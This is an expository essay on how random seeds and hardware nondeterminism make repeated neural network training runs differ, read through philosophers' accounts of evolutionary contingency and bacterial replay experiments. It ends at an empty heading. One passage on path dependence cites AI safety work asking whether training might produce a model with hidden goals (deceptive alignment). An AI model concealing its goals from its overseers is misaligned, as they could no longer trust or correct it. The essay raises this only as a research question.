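# Random seeds, repeated training runs and the contingency of what neural networks learn

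## What changes when the same training is run again

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. The smallest image classifiers have a few thousand weights, and large language models have billions. The weights are set by a training procedure rather than by a programmer. The procedure starts from random values and changes them in many small steps until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Several parts of this procedure involve chance, so running it twice produces two different networks.

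Two networks trained the same way but with different random seeds usually get nearly the same score on a standard test. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained one small image classifier 10,000 times with different seeds. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Networks with such similar scores can still respond differently to inputs unlike the training examples, and can differ in how they compute their answers internally. Researchers repeat training to learn which properties appear in every run and which are particular to one. This matters because most tests of an AI system examine a single trained model.

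Here, a training recipe is everything the developer fixes on purpose: the architecture (the layout of the network), the data, the objective and the settings. A training run is one complete execution of the recipe, from starting weights to finished model.

### How training works and where chance enters

A network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. A training step has three parts, which Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, list as a forward pass, a gradient calculation and a weight update. In the forward pass the network processes a small batch of examples, and a formula called the loss measures how far its outputs lie from the desired ones. The gradient calculation then finds, for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that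 weight grew slightly. The update moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is a weight, L is the loss and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. Gradient descent repeats this step over thousands or millions of batches.

*Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) lists the usual ways in which training is deliberately randomized. The starting weights are random because units that began with identical weights would receive identical updates and remain copies of one another. The examples are shuffled so that the network does not see long stretches of one kind. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each step, which discourages reliance on any single unit. Data augmentation alters the training examples at random, for instance by cropping pictures.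 Some training methods add other randomness. For example, the image generators studied in *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) receive fresh random noise at every training step.

These sources overlap in their effects. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports how much the final loss of a language model with 300 million weights varied across runs. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights did, and 0.0072 when only the data order did. If the two effects were independent and additive, the joint figure would have been about 0.0105. These estimates are rough because each comes from five runs, but Dufour and colleagues found the same pattern in their image generators, where varying one source alone reproduced between 51% and 77% of the full spread. A researcher who fixes one source of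 chance should therefore expect most of the variation to remain.

Developers train language models in phases, each with its own random draws. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which the model learns from a very large body of text, typically by predicting what comes next. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Post-training covers the later phases, including fine-tuning, that shape the model's behavior, such as how it follows instructions and what it refuses. At intervals, the software saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the weights at that moment, which researchers can examine or use to resume training.

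Runs that share a pretrained starting point tend to end closer together. When Picard fine-tuned pretrained image classifiers with 50 random seeds each, the best and worst runs of any one classifier differed by less than half a point. That figure doesn't include any variation that repeating the pretraining would have added.

### What a seed fixes and what it leaves open

Computers produce these random draws with a pseudo-random number generator, a program that turns a starting number, called the random seed, into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. The same seed gives the same sequence, so in principle one seed fixes the starting weights, the data order, the dropout and the augmentation.

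In practice the seed has to set every random number generator in the software. In the experiments of *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), it controlled the starting weights and the dropout but not the shuffling of the data. All three runs in each comparison therefore saw the examples in the same order, and the reported spread covered only part of the randomness in training. The same seed can also have different effects on different machines. Donaghy and colleagues note that a processor, an Nvidia graphics chip and an Apple one generate three different sequences from the same seed, and that changing the number of machines that share the work normally changes the order of the data.

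Even with identical random draws on identical machines, two runs can differ because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds up to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still affect the result, and a graphics chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel in an order that can change from run to run. Some software also times several methods of calculation at the start of a run and uses whichever is fastest, which can vary between runs. The small arithmetic differences that remain when the seed is the same are called hardware nondeterminism. They begin in the last digits and can grow during training.

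In the early 2020s, Pham and colleagues fixed every seed and trained an image classifier with 36.5 million weights sixteen times on one machine. Accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%, a spread of 2.9 points. When the seeds were not fixed, the widest spread for the same network was 2.8 points, so fixing the seeds did not visibly reduce the variation. Accuracy on pictures of camels varied much more, from 38.1% to 90.5%, but the test set had only 21 such pictures, so this range is 8 to 19 correct answers. The spread also depended heavily on the network. Accuracy for the smallest one they tried, with about 7,000 weights, varied by only 0.1 point under fixed seeds.

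Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, separated the two kinds of chance more cleanly by also running a condition with varied seeds and exactly repeatable arithmetic. For a standard classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, hardware nondeterminism alone gave accuracies with a standard deviation of only 0.05 percentage points, yet two such runs disagreed on 14.68% of the test pictures. Varying the seeds alone produced 14.89% disagreement. Accuracy can barely change while about one answer in seven does, because the pictures that only the first run gets right are roughly as numerous as those that only the second gets right, and because two runs can give different wrong answers for the same picture.

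Later work qualifies the picture in two respects. The effect on an overall score can be very small: Dufour and colleagues retrained an image generator 24 times with all seeds fixed, and although the weights typically ended 5–6% of their total size apart, the standard score for image quality had a standard deviation of 0.047, against 0.438 when the seeds varied. (That score describes a whole set of images, and changes to single images could cancel within it.)

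The extra computing time needed for exact repeatability has also changed. Zhuang and colleagues found that exactly repeatable arithmetic took up to 746% of the normal computing time on one older chip, although some networks took almost no extra time. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that it had made the calculations for training a large language model repeatable with minimal loss of speed. Donaghy and colleagues went further with a model of 1.6 billion weights, publishing a checkpoint every 100 steps so that outsiders can replay any step on different makes of hardware and match it to the last bit. Developers can now remove hardware nondeterminism and reproduce one outcome exactly, but a different seed may still produce a different outcome.

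### Four ways in which two networks can be the same

Two trained networks can match in their weights, their outputs on familiar data, their outputs on unfamiliar data, or their internal computation. Familiar data means new examples from the same source as the training data. Unfamiliar data, which researchers call out-of-distribution, comes from a different source or follows a different pattern. Much confusion about repeated training comes from taking evidence about one kind of match as evidence about another.

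Weights are the easiest to compare and the least informative. Take a network with one input x and two hidden units, so called because they sit between input and output:

f(x) = a₁ · max(0, w₁x) + a₂ · max(0, w₂x)

Let network A have w₁ = 1, a₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and a₂ = 3. For x = 4 the output is 2 · 4 + 3 · 0 = 8, and for x = −4 it is 2 · 0 + 3 · 4 = 12. Network B has the two units swapped, so w₁ = −1, a₁ = 3, w₂ = 1 and a₂ = 2. All four weights differ from those in the same positions in A, but B gives the same output as A for every x, because the order of two terms does not affect their sum.

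A layer of ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders without changing what the network computes. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) traces this permutation symmetry to work by Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990. Some changes to the values of the weights also preserve the function, such as doubling w₁ and halving a₁ in network A. A distance between two sets of weights therefore doesn't by itself show that the networks behave differently.

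Outputs are better evidence, though the ImageNet result shows that comparing scores is a weak check. Comparing answers item by item is a stronger check, but even close agreement may not carry over to other inputs. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* that two models may agree simply because the test items are easy, and that out-of-distribution inputs tend to widen the differences.

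### Underspecification

Models that agree on familiar data can disagree elsewhere because of underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that score equally well on held-out data from the training source. They compare it to a set of equations with too many unknowns. The equation x + y = 10 has the solutions (3, 7) and (5, 5), and nothing in it favours either. Similarly, training data and a test score can leave open which of several rules a model learns.

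Suppose a developer wants a network to sort pictures by shape, with circles labelled A and squares labelled B. In the training data, every circle happens to be red and every square blue. A network could label every training picture correctly using either shape or colour.

| Picture | In the training data? | Shape rule | Colour rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | Yes | A | A |
| Blue square | Yes | B | B |
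| Blue circle | No | A | B |
| Red square | No | B | A |

The shape rule and the colour rule both score 100% in training and on any test made of more red circles and blue squares. They disagree on every blue circle and red square. If those pictures are labelled by shape, the network with the shape rule scores 100% and the one with the colour rule scores zero. Other rules also fit the training data. For example, a network that answers A only for red circles would answer B to both new kinds of picture and score 50% on an even mix of them.

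Underspecification allows training runs to differ but doesn't guarantee that they will. The training recipe may favour colour so strongly that every seed leads to the colour rule, or different seeds may lead to different rules. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports models of the second kind, in which starting weights and data order affected accuracy on unfamiliar data but not on familiar data.

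D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from a more familiar fault, in which relying on the wrong cue improves a model's score on the training data. Their example is a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse. With this kind of fault, every run should show the same defect. If runs score alike in training but differ widely on a new test, that suggests underspecification.

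Real networks may also learn cues that the experimenter did not have in mind, so a test built around two candidate rules can separate models clearly and still misdescribe what they learned. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents, identical except for the seed, to reach a yellow line in a small maze, then offered each a choice between a yellow gem and a green line. Some chose the gem and others the line, as if the first group had learned colour and the second shape. But screens make yellow from red and green light, so for an agent that had learned to look for the green component, the green line would match just as well. In a simplified maze, this colour-channel effect accounted for a little over half of the variation in one such preference.

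### The same answers by different means

Two networks might produce the same output for every possible input and still work differently. For example, one program can add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another uses the formula n(n + 1)/2, and both get 5,050. Researchers who look for such differences inside networks often look for circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

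In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks to read a string of ones and zeros and track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find the units that carried the answer, the researchers replaced the activity of a chosen set of units with their activity on a different string, then checked whether the output changed to match that string. The smallest set that passed this test at least 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

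The exact counts depend partly on the nine-in-ten threshold. In a second experiment, on language models that differed only in their seed, every model needed two components at that threshold, but some needed three when He and colleagues raised it to 95%. A difference in circuit size may therefore reflect only a small difference between models near the cut-off. Even so, matching outputs do not show that two networks match internally, as Klabunde and colleagues stress, although clearly different outputs do show that the networks differ internally.

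## What it means to call a training outcome contingent

An outcome is contingent if it happened but did not have to. Suppose one run of a training recipe produces a network that sorts pictures by shape, and another produces one that sorts them by colour. Calling the result contingent could mean that the recipe left it to chance, or that something early in the run made the difference, such as which feature the network learned first. A training process can have one of these properties without the other, and detecting them takes different experiments. Philosophers of biology have worked on this distinction for decades because the history of life raises the same problem.

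### Gould's replay of the tape of life

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote about the Burgess Shale, a deposit in western Canada that holds fossils of animals from about 500 million years ago. Gould believed that many of these animals had body plans that have since died out. He suspected that the animals were equally well adapted in different ways, and that survival was closer to a lottery than to a contest the same animals would always win. One survivor was *Pikaia*, which Gould took to be an ancestor of the vertebrates. In another draw, *Pikaia* might have died out, and there might be no fish, birds or humans.

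Palaeontologists have since placed many of the strangest Burgess animals on early branches of groups that still exist, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Macroevolution*, so fewer body plans may have vanished than Gould thought. The book's best-known idea is a thought experiment that doesn't depend on how those animals are classified. Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to some past moment, erasing everything that followed and letting it run again. He expected a radically different result.

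The book is ambiguous about where the replay starts. In *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required* (2017), the philosopher John Beatty collects passages in which the replay begins "from an identical starting point" and others in which Gould first alters some early event slightly and then lets history run.

Beatty argues that Gould needed the identical version because he wanted to know whether *Pikaia* survived by luck. A replay that started with *Pikaia* already extinct would show how much its survival mattered, but not whether it could easily have died out. Replays from before the extinction could show both, because the survivors might differ each time.

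Biologists have since used bacteria to run small versions of the experiment that Gould thought nobody could ever run. Anyone with a saved checkpoint and enough computing time can run both the identical and the altered version on a neural network. In the identical version, a researcher resumes training several times from the same unchanged checkpoint, shuffling the remaining data differently each time. In the altered version, the researcher changes a few weights in the checkpoint and resumes training with the original data order, on hardware with exactly repeatable arithmetic so that nothing else differs. If runs of the identical version end differently, chance after the checkpoint can change the outcome. If changing the weights leads to a different ending, the outcome depends on the state at the checkpoint.

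### Unpredictability and causal dependence

Beatty (2006) named the two senses of contingency in *Replaying Life's Tape*. In the unpredictability sense, an outcome is contingent if the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. In the causal-dependence sense, it is contingent if the outcome would have differed had an earlier state differed. The word "unpredictability" can mislead because, as Wong (2020) notes in *Evolutionary Contingency as Non-Trivial Objective Probability*, the claim is about how the process behaves, regardless of what anyone knows about it.

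Beatty's example of causal dependence is the whale. Whales and fish both lack legs, which are of little use for swimming. But natural selection started from different bodies in the two cases. Whales descend from four-legged animals and still have the remains of a pelvis.

The final position of a marble released inside a bowl has neither kind of contingency. The marble comes to rest at the bottom every time, whether it is released repeatedly from the same point or from different points.

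Two variations on the bowl show that each sense of contingency can hold without the other. Wong, adapting an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, gives the bowl two wells, and a marble always ends in the well on the side where it was released. The outcome depends on the starting point, but the same starting point always leads to the same outcome. In the opposite case, a funnel would carry the marble from any release point onto the same narrow ridge, where it would fall left or right with equal chance. The outcome would be unpredictable, but the release point would not affect it.

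Even specialists can confuse the two. Beatty cites a study of Caribbean lizards by Jonathan Losos and colleagues, which opens with the idea that unique past events strongly influence later evolution. It then states, as a corollary, that repeated evolutionary events would turn out very differently. This does not follow if the repeats start from identical conditions, because the same past could lead to the same result each time. Losos told Beatty that the sentence was about repeats that start from different conditions.

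The two kinds of contingency can also work against each other. Beatty points out that random mutation makes the future somewhat independent of the past, while inherited constraints preserve the past's influence. Similarly, a lot of randomness late in a training run could erase the effect of the early state and still leave the final rule uncertain.

Historians usually have both senses in mind. Beatty's combined definition is that earlier states were necessary, or nearly so, but not sufficient for the outcome. *Replaying Evolution*, an article in American Scientist, quotes a shorter version, in which the future depends on a past that "was not bound to happen, but did."

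### Contingency as a set of probabilities

Beatty's combined definition is too strict for most training runs. A network that starts to rely on colour may still learn shape later, so early reliance on shape makes that outcome more likely but is not necessary for it. The philosopher Eric Desjardins offers a definition that can cover such cases. His thesis *Historicity in Biology* (2009) treats retaining information about the past as the basic property of a historical process, and argues that this requires both divergent outcomes and causal dependence. Ereshefsky and Turner (2019), in *Historicity and Explanation*, summarize the three conditions in Desjardins's later work: more than one past state was possible, more than one outcome was possible, and the probability of an outcome depends on which past state occurred.

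Return to the earlier example of red circles and blue squares, where the shape rule is the general one that the developer wants. Suppose that early in training the network is in one of two states, each with probability 0.5. In state A it has begun to respond to shape, and in state B to colour. From A it goes on to learn the general rule with probability 0.9, and from B with probability 0.2. These numbers are invented. The overall probability is:

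P(general) = P(A) · P(general | A) + P(B) · P(general | B)
= 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.55

The vertical bar means "given". Now compare this process with three others that have the same two early states, each again with probability 0.5.

| Process | General rule from A | General rule from B | Overall | Does the early state matter? | Is the outcome still open after it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | Yes | Yes |
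| Late lottery | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | No | Yes |
| Two wells | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Single bowl | 1 | 1 | 1 | No | No |

A researcher who looked only at finished models could not distinguish the path-dependent process from the late lottery, because in a hundred runs each process would produce about 55 networks with the general rule and 45 without it. The researcher could tell them apart by also recording the early states. In the path-dependent process, about 82% of the networks with the general rule passed through A (0.45 out of 0.55), compared with 11% of the others (0.05 out of 0.45). In the late lottery, half of each group passed through A.

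The early state is therefore useful for prediction only in the path-dependent process. Without it, the best guess for either process is that the network will learn the general rule, which is right 55% of the time. Someone who sees the early state of a path-dependent run can guess "general" after A and "colour" after B, and will be right 85% of the time. In the late lottery, seeing the early state leaves the figure at 55%. If a developer found a way to start every run in state A, the path-dependent process would produce the general rule 90% of the time, but the late lottery would still produce it 55% of the time.

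Such figures alone do not show causal dependence, because "has begun to respond to shape" describes only part of the network's state. Some feature of the starting weights might make a network respond to shape early and also, through a separate mechanism, make it learn the general rule later. The early response would then predict the outcome without causing it, and inducing that response would not help the network learn the rule. To show causal dependence, a researcher has to change the early state and see whether the outcomes change.

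Desjardins's conditions also allow a contingent outcome to be highly predictable, and Ereshefsky and Turner agree. If the general rule had probability 0.99 from A and 0.90 from B, it would appear in about 94% of runs, but a run that passed through B would still be ten times as likely to miss it as one that passed through A. According to Wong, Desjardins lets the degree of path dependence vary with the gap between the probabilities (0.7 in the worked example), the number of paths that lead to the outcome (fewer paths mean more dependence), and how different the possible outcomes are. If two rules disagreed on only one picture in a million, a large gap between the probabilities would rarely matter.

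Ereshefsky and Turner want to use the word "historical" more narrowly. They hold that an explanation that mentions only the initial conditions is an ordinary causal explanation, and that a historical one must also describe the events between the start and the outcome. The worked example meets this standard if the starting weights are the initial condition and states A and B come later, but not if A and B are just two sets of starting weights. The distinction matters in practice because a developer could test starting weights before training, but would have to watch the run to observe a later event.

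### Whether it could have been otherwise

An outcome can causally depend on earlier events and still have been bound to happen. Wong gives the example of trains from London, where every train to Paris has to pass through Lille. Arriving in Paris depends on reaching Lille, and boarding at a different platform could take a passenger to another country. But the signs are clear and the trains are reliable, so passengers for Paris nearly always get there. Wong makes the same point with the two-well bowl. If a right-handed person always releases the marble on the right, it will always end in the right well, even though releasing it on the left would have changed the result.

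Wong concludes that a definition of contingency has to include how likely the alternative pasts were. Suppose state B in the table's two-well process arose in one run out of a million instead of half of them. The outcome would depend just as strongly on the early state, but the general rule would appear in 999,999 runs out of a million. The outcome would still be contingent in Beatty's causal-dependence sense, even though it would be settled for nearly all practical purposes.

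The definition of path dependence used by some economists has the same gap. On the definition Wong discusses, a process is path-dependent if its own history changes its probabilities, which can be true even of a process with only one possible ending. If networks learned three skills in many different orders, with each order changing what they learned next, but all ended up with the same skills, the order would be contingent but the finished model would not.

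Under Wong's own proposal, an outcome is contingent if its overall probability is strictly between 0 and 1 within a stated range of possible histories, and the lower the probability, the more contingent the outcome. For training, the natural range is every run of one recipe. The general rule has probability 0.55 in that range, so it is contingent. The probability is 0.9 if the range includes only runs that passed through A, and it could be almost anything if the range covers all the slightly different recipes that several laboratories might use. A claim that some behavior is contingent is therefore incomplete unless it states the range.

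This definition suits a developer who wants to know how often a recipe goes wrong, but it gives the path-dependent process and the late lottery the same score. *Spare Thoughts on Contingency*, an essay on the philosophy blog Extinct, argues instead that calling an outcome contingent draws attention to the particular events that led to it, as well as saying that things could have gone differently. By that standard the late lottery would hardly qualify, at least if no particular later event made the difference. Wong can recover the distinction by comparing ranges, since runs through A and runs through B have different probabilities in the path-dependent process and the same probability in the late lottery. Wong also accepts that Desjardins's account does equally well and that there may be no single correct definition. For training, it seems best to report both the overall probability and the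 probabilities from each early state, because either can change without the other.

### Where the contingency comes from

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Derek Turner, also a philosopher of biology, reads Gould as making a more specific claim. In Turner's reading, Gould cared most about the random sorting of species or larger groups, in which, as in a fair lottery, some survive and others die out for reasons unrelated to how well adapted they are.

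This has a close parallel in underspecification, where success on the training data cannot explain why one run ends with shape and another with colour. But the possible outcomes need not be equally likely. Many recipes might favour colour because it is easier to learn, and produce the general rule in only one run out of ten. A strict requirement of unbiased sorting would exclude such a recipe, even though its outcome still varies with the seed and the developer still has reason to care. Random sorting also doesn't guarantee different outcomes. If species die out in random order until none are left, the result is the same whatever the order.

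Beatty's 2006 paper focuses on a different source of chance: mutation and the order in which mutations arise. McConwell and Currie (2017), in *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency*, argue that Beatty and Turner may not really disagree, since Beatty may be concerned with change within populations and Turner with the survival of whole groups. They argue that settling what is responsible for contingency requires specifying both the pattern to explain and the process that might have produced it.

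They also point out that natural selection can itself be a source of contingency. Their example is the three-colour vision of some primates, which may have spread because it helped their ancestors find ripe fruit. This required the trait to be heritable and to spread after those ancestors had begun to eat fruit. The result therefore depends on initial conditions and the order of events, even though selection produced it. So evidence that an outcome was contingent does not by itself show that selection was weak.

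Gradient descent moves the weights from their current values in the direction that reduces the loss, so two networks that start in different places may learn different rules under the same objective. The random draws create a small initial difference, which gradient descent can then enlarge. Variation between runs is therefore poor evidence that the objective had little influence on what the networks learned.

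McConwell and Currie's advice about sources is harder to follow when several sources overlap, as the starting weights and the data order did in the language models described earlier, because no single source accounts for the variation. Their advice to specify the pattern is easier to apply and just as important. For the ImageNet classifier, for example, the score was barely contingent, but many of the individual answers were contingent.

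### Path dependence in machine learning

Researchers in AI safety took up similar questions in the early 2020s. In 2022 Evan Hubinger used the idea of path dependence in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* to discuss whether training might produce a model with hidden goals. Later that year, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, defined path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of its training process. (An inductive bias is a tendency of a training method to produce some rules more often than others that fit the data equally well.)

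They described two extremes. With maximum path dependence, the circuits that form early differ between runs, survive to the end and strongly affect the finished model. An early feature might, for example, reduce the loss so much that little gradient is left to build an alternative. With minimum path dependence, all runs produce much the same model, and new circuits often replace old ones late in training. In one of their diagrams, two runs develop different features and seem to be heading for different outcomes, until a late component forms in both and removes the difference.

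The definition is closest to Beatty's causal-dependence sense, but Hebbar and Hubinger use the term for a cluster of eight properties that covers both senses. One property is how much finished models differ across random seeds, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is given the training recipe. Others concern causal dependence, including how strongly early interventions affect the final model. Another is whether inspecting the model halfway through training would predict the result. Hebbar and Hubinger grouped these properties because they suspected, without proof, that the properties were correlated.

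The late lottery shows why the correlation could fail. Its finished models vary widely between seeds, which would count as high path dependence, but the early state has no effect on the outcome, which would count as low. Hebbar and Hubinger recognized that placing every training process on a single scale assumes a trade-off between consistency across runs and consistency over time within a run, and they left open whether that trade-off exists.

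The difference would affect how developers test models during training. Hebbar and Hubinger argued that high path dependence makes early tests more reliable, because properties found halfway through training are likely to last. In the worked example, finding state A in an early test would raise the probability of the general rule from 55% to 90%, whereas in the late lottery it would not change the probability. A large spread across seeds therefore does not by itself justify trusting an early test.

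Two readers of the essay disagreed about whether training is path-dependent if virtually every random start leads to the same result but a simple intervention could change it. One argued that such training could be highly path-dependent, and described a small network, 500 units wide, trained on toy data. Adding a penalty on large weights for roughly the first 100 steps and then removing it led the network to divide the data differently, and the new division lasted for at least 5,000 steps. The other reader accepted that such an intervention would probably work but would not call this path dependence, because the path makes practically no difference across the runs that random starts actually produce.

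Their disagreement matches the difference between Beatty's causal-dependence sense of contingency and Wong's definition. The probabilities across seeds show how much ordinary runs vary, but someone who wants to steer training needs to know what a small intervention would do. Repeating training with new seeds measures those probabilities but could miss the effect of an intervention entirely, because a state that almost never arises by chance will almost never appear in the sample.

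### Contingency in a deterministic run

A process is deterministic if its complete state at one time and the rules it follows allow only one future. A training run with a fixed seed and exactly repeatable arithmetic is deterministic, so it may seem that its outcome could not have been different.

Philosophers disagree about whether contingency requires a break in determinism. In 2006 Beatty denied that the unpredictability sense of contingency involved anything so mysterious. Ereshefsky and Turner report that he later tied contingency to indeterminism and argued that there would be no point in telling the history of a fully deterministic world to someone who knew its laws and starting conditions. They reply that real people never have such complete knowledge, so they would need historical explanations even in a deterministic world. Turner's account of random sorting does not require indeterminism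 either. The forces on a coin may determine how each toss lands, but a long series of tosses will still come up heads about half the time.

A seeded training run is like one of those tosses. Suppose a developer runs the path-dependent recipe with the seeds 1 to 1,000, and about 550 of the networks learn the general rule. Each seed always gives the same result, so repeating seed 17 a hundred times would produce a hundred identical networks. The 55% figure is still a fact about the recipe. The recipe alone does not determine which rule a network learns. That also depends on the seed, which is an arbitrary number, and in practice nobody can tell which rule a seed will produce without running the training.

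Training a network again with a different seed fits both of Gould's replays, depending on what counts as the starting point. If the starting point is only the recipe, the runs begin from identical conditions and end differently, which is unpredictability. If it also includes the seed, the runs begin from slightly altered conditions, and the outcome depends causally on the alteration. Beatty objected that Gould's altered replay left the source of the alteration unexplained, but in training the source is known, because the experimenter changed the seed.

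Someone who only wants to reproduce one model could reasonably count the seed as part of the recipe, since it is a setting that a developer can choose and publish. But fixing the seed is a poor basis for claims about the next model, because the same seed can produce different random numbers on a different make of chip. A developer who retrained on new hardware might in effect be drawing again from the 1,000 seeds.

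Choosing among seeds is different, because the choice becomes part of the procedure. If a developer trains five networks independently with the path-dependent recipe, the probability that at least one learns the general rule is 1 − 0.45⁵, or about 98%. To benefit from this, the developer needs a way to find one that learned the rule, and testing the networks on more red circles and blue squares will not help.

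## Replay experiments in evolutionary biology

Bacteria suit small-scale replay experiments because they divide several times a day, they survive freezing, and a single cell can start many identical populations. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews the experiments and sorts them into three designs that test different senses of contingency.

### Three designs

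In a parallel replay, several copies of one population evolve under the same conditions. If they end up different, chance events must have caused the differences as they evolved, so this design tests contingency in the sense of unpredictability. It does not show when the populations diverged or which event mattered.

In a restart replay, researchers revive stored samples from several points in a population's evolutionary history, let many copies of each evolve again, and count how often the outcome of interest recurs. If copies of a single sample end differently, the outcome was not yet determined at that point. If later samples produce the outcome more often than earlier ones, something that happened in between made it more likely, which is evidence of causal dependence. Blount and colleagues consider this design the closest to Gould's thought experiment.

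In a historical-difference experiment, populations first acquire different pasts, for example by living on different foods, and then all move to the same new environment. If populations with different pasts still differ at the end, the outcome may depend causally on the past. To rule out chance in the new environment, researchers need several copies of each population to measure how much copies with the same past differ.

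Of the 51 studies that Blount and colleagues surveyed, 35 used parallel replays, 14 used historical differences and 5 used restarts (a few used more than one design). Blount and colleagues chose the studies for variety and did not pool the results statistically, so the survey is better evidence of which outcomes are possible than of how common they are.

### The long-term experiment with *E. coli*

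Richard Lenski began the best-known parallel replay in 1988, with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. All twelve descend from one strain and live in identical flasks of broth, with a little glucose as food. Every day a researcher moves 1% of each population into fresh broth, where it grows a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven generations. No cells enter from outside and the bacteria do not exchange genes, so mutation is the only source of new variation. Every 500 generations, or about 75 days, the team freezes a sample of each population. American Scientist calls these samples a living fossil record, because the cells start growing again when thawed.

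After 60,000 generations, all the populations had larger cells than the ancestor and grew faster on glucose, and most had reached very similar fitness. Fitness here means how well a strain multiplies in competition with another in the same flask. But half the populations had evolved much higher mutation rates, and several had split into two or more lineages that lived side by side, though only one population looked different to the naked eye.

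### The citrate case

The broth also contains citrate, about thirteen times as much as glucose by weight, but *E. coli* normally cannot feed on it when oxygen is present. In January 2003, after more than 33,000 generations, a researcher noticed that one flask was much cloudier than the other eleven. Researchers suspected contamination, ended the population and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. Within three weeks the flask was cloudy again, and tests showed that *E. coli* in it were living on citrate. Researchers later found the first citrate users in the sample from generation 31,500. None of the other eleven populations has evolved the ability, although it is highly beneficial in this broth.

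The trait may have needed either a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or a more ordinary mutation that worked only in cells that had already acquired certain others.

In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski used restart replays to tell these explanations apart. They took cells from 16 points in the population's history and ran three series of replays. Citrate use evolved in 4 of 72 populations in the first series, 5 of 340 in the second and 8 of 2,800 in the third. All 17 successes came from cells frozen at generation 20,000 or later. The team also searched 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor and 9 trillion cells grown from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations, and found no citrate users.

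The results suggest that some change before generation 20,000 made citrate use easier to evolve. If one rare mutation had been enough, replays from early cells should have succeeded about as often as replays from late ones. The earlier change did not make citrate use certain to evolve, since only about one replay in 190 succeeded overall. Citrate use therefore comes close to Beatty's combined definition of contingency, in which the past is necessary, or nearly so, but not sufficient.

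The replays showed roughly when citrate use became more likely to evolve, but not why. By generation 20,000 the population had split into three long-lived lineages. Replays from all three could produce citrate users, but the lineage that originally evolved citrate use succeeded significantly more often, which suggests that a second enabling step occurred after the split. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) note in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive potential* that successes were too rare for further replays to narrow the search for the cause.

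Leon and colleagues also tried a more direct method. Geneticists already knew that the first weak ability to use citrate came from a mutation that duplicated a stretch of DNA, placing the gene for a citrate transporter beside a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present. The team built an equivalent change into the ancestor and 23 later strains, then made each altered strain compete with an otherwise identical one. The change raised the ancestor's fitness by about 1%, which was barely detectable. It was harmful in 11 of the 23 later strains, and cut fitness by more than 20% in five of those 11. In the strain where the mutation had originally appeared, it raised fitness by about 2%.

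Their explanation has three stages. Early on, the mutation would have helped slightly, but cells carrying it would have lost out to others with much better mutations for growing on glucose. Then the population adapted in ways that made the mutation harmful. Later mutations removed the harm, and adaptation to glucose had slowed by then, so weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve. In this account, the population's history first made citrate use less likely and then more likely, rather than enabling it through a single mutation. The account is incomplete, because inserting a finished mutation tests its effects but not how often it arises. The 2008 team had concluded that later cells produced citrate users at a higher rate, and both effects may have contributed.

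Some microbiologists doubt that the case says much about contingency. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, defend earlier work in which their group bred citrate users by selecting for them directly. The group had predicted that the long wait was due to the conditions of Lenski's experiment, not a need for enabling mutations. Blount and colleagues reply that isolating such mutants took prolonged, intense and focused selection. The two positions are partly compatible because, as Wong's definition implies, an outcome can be rare under one set of conditions and common under another. Direct selection removes much of the competition from better glucose users, which Leon and colleagues blame for the delay. But it does not explain why, under unchanged conditions, later cells evolved citrate use when earlier ones did not.

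### A replay that refuted a causal story

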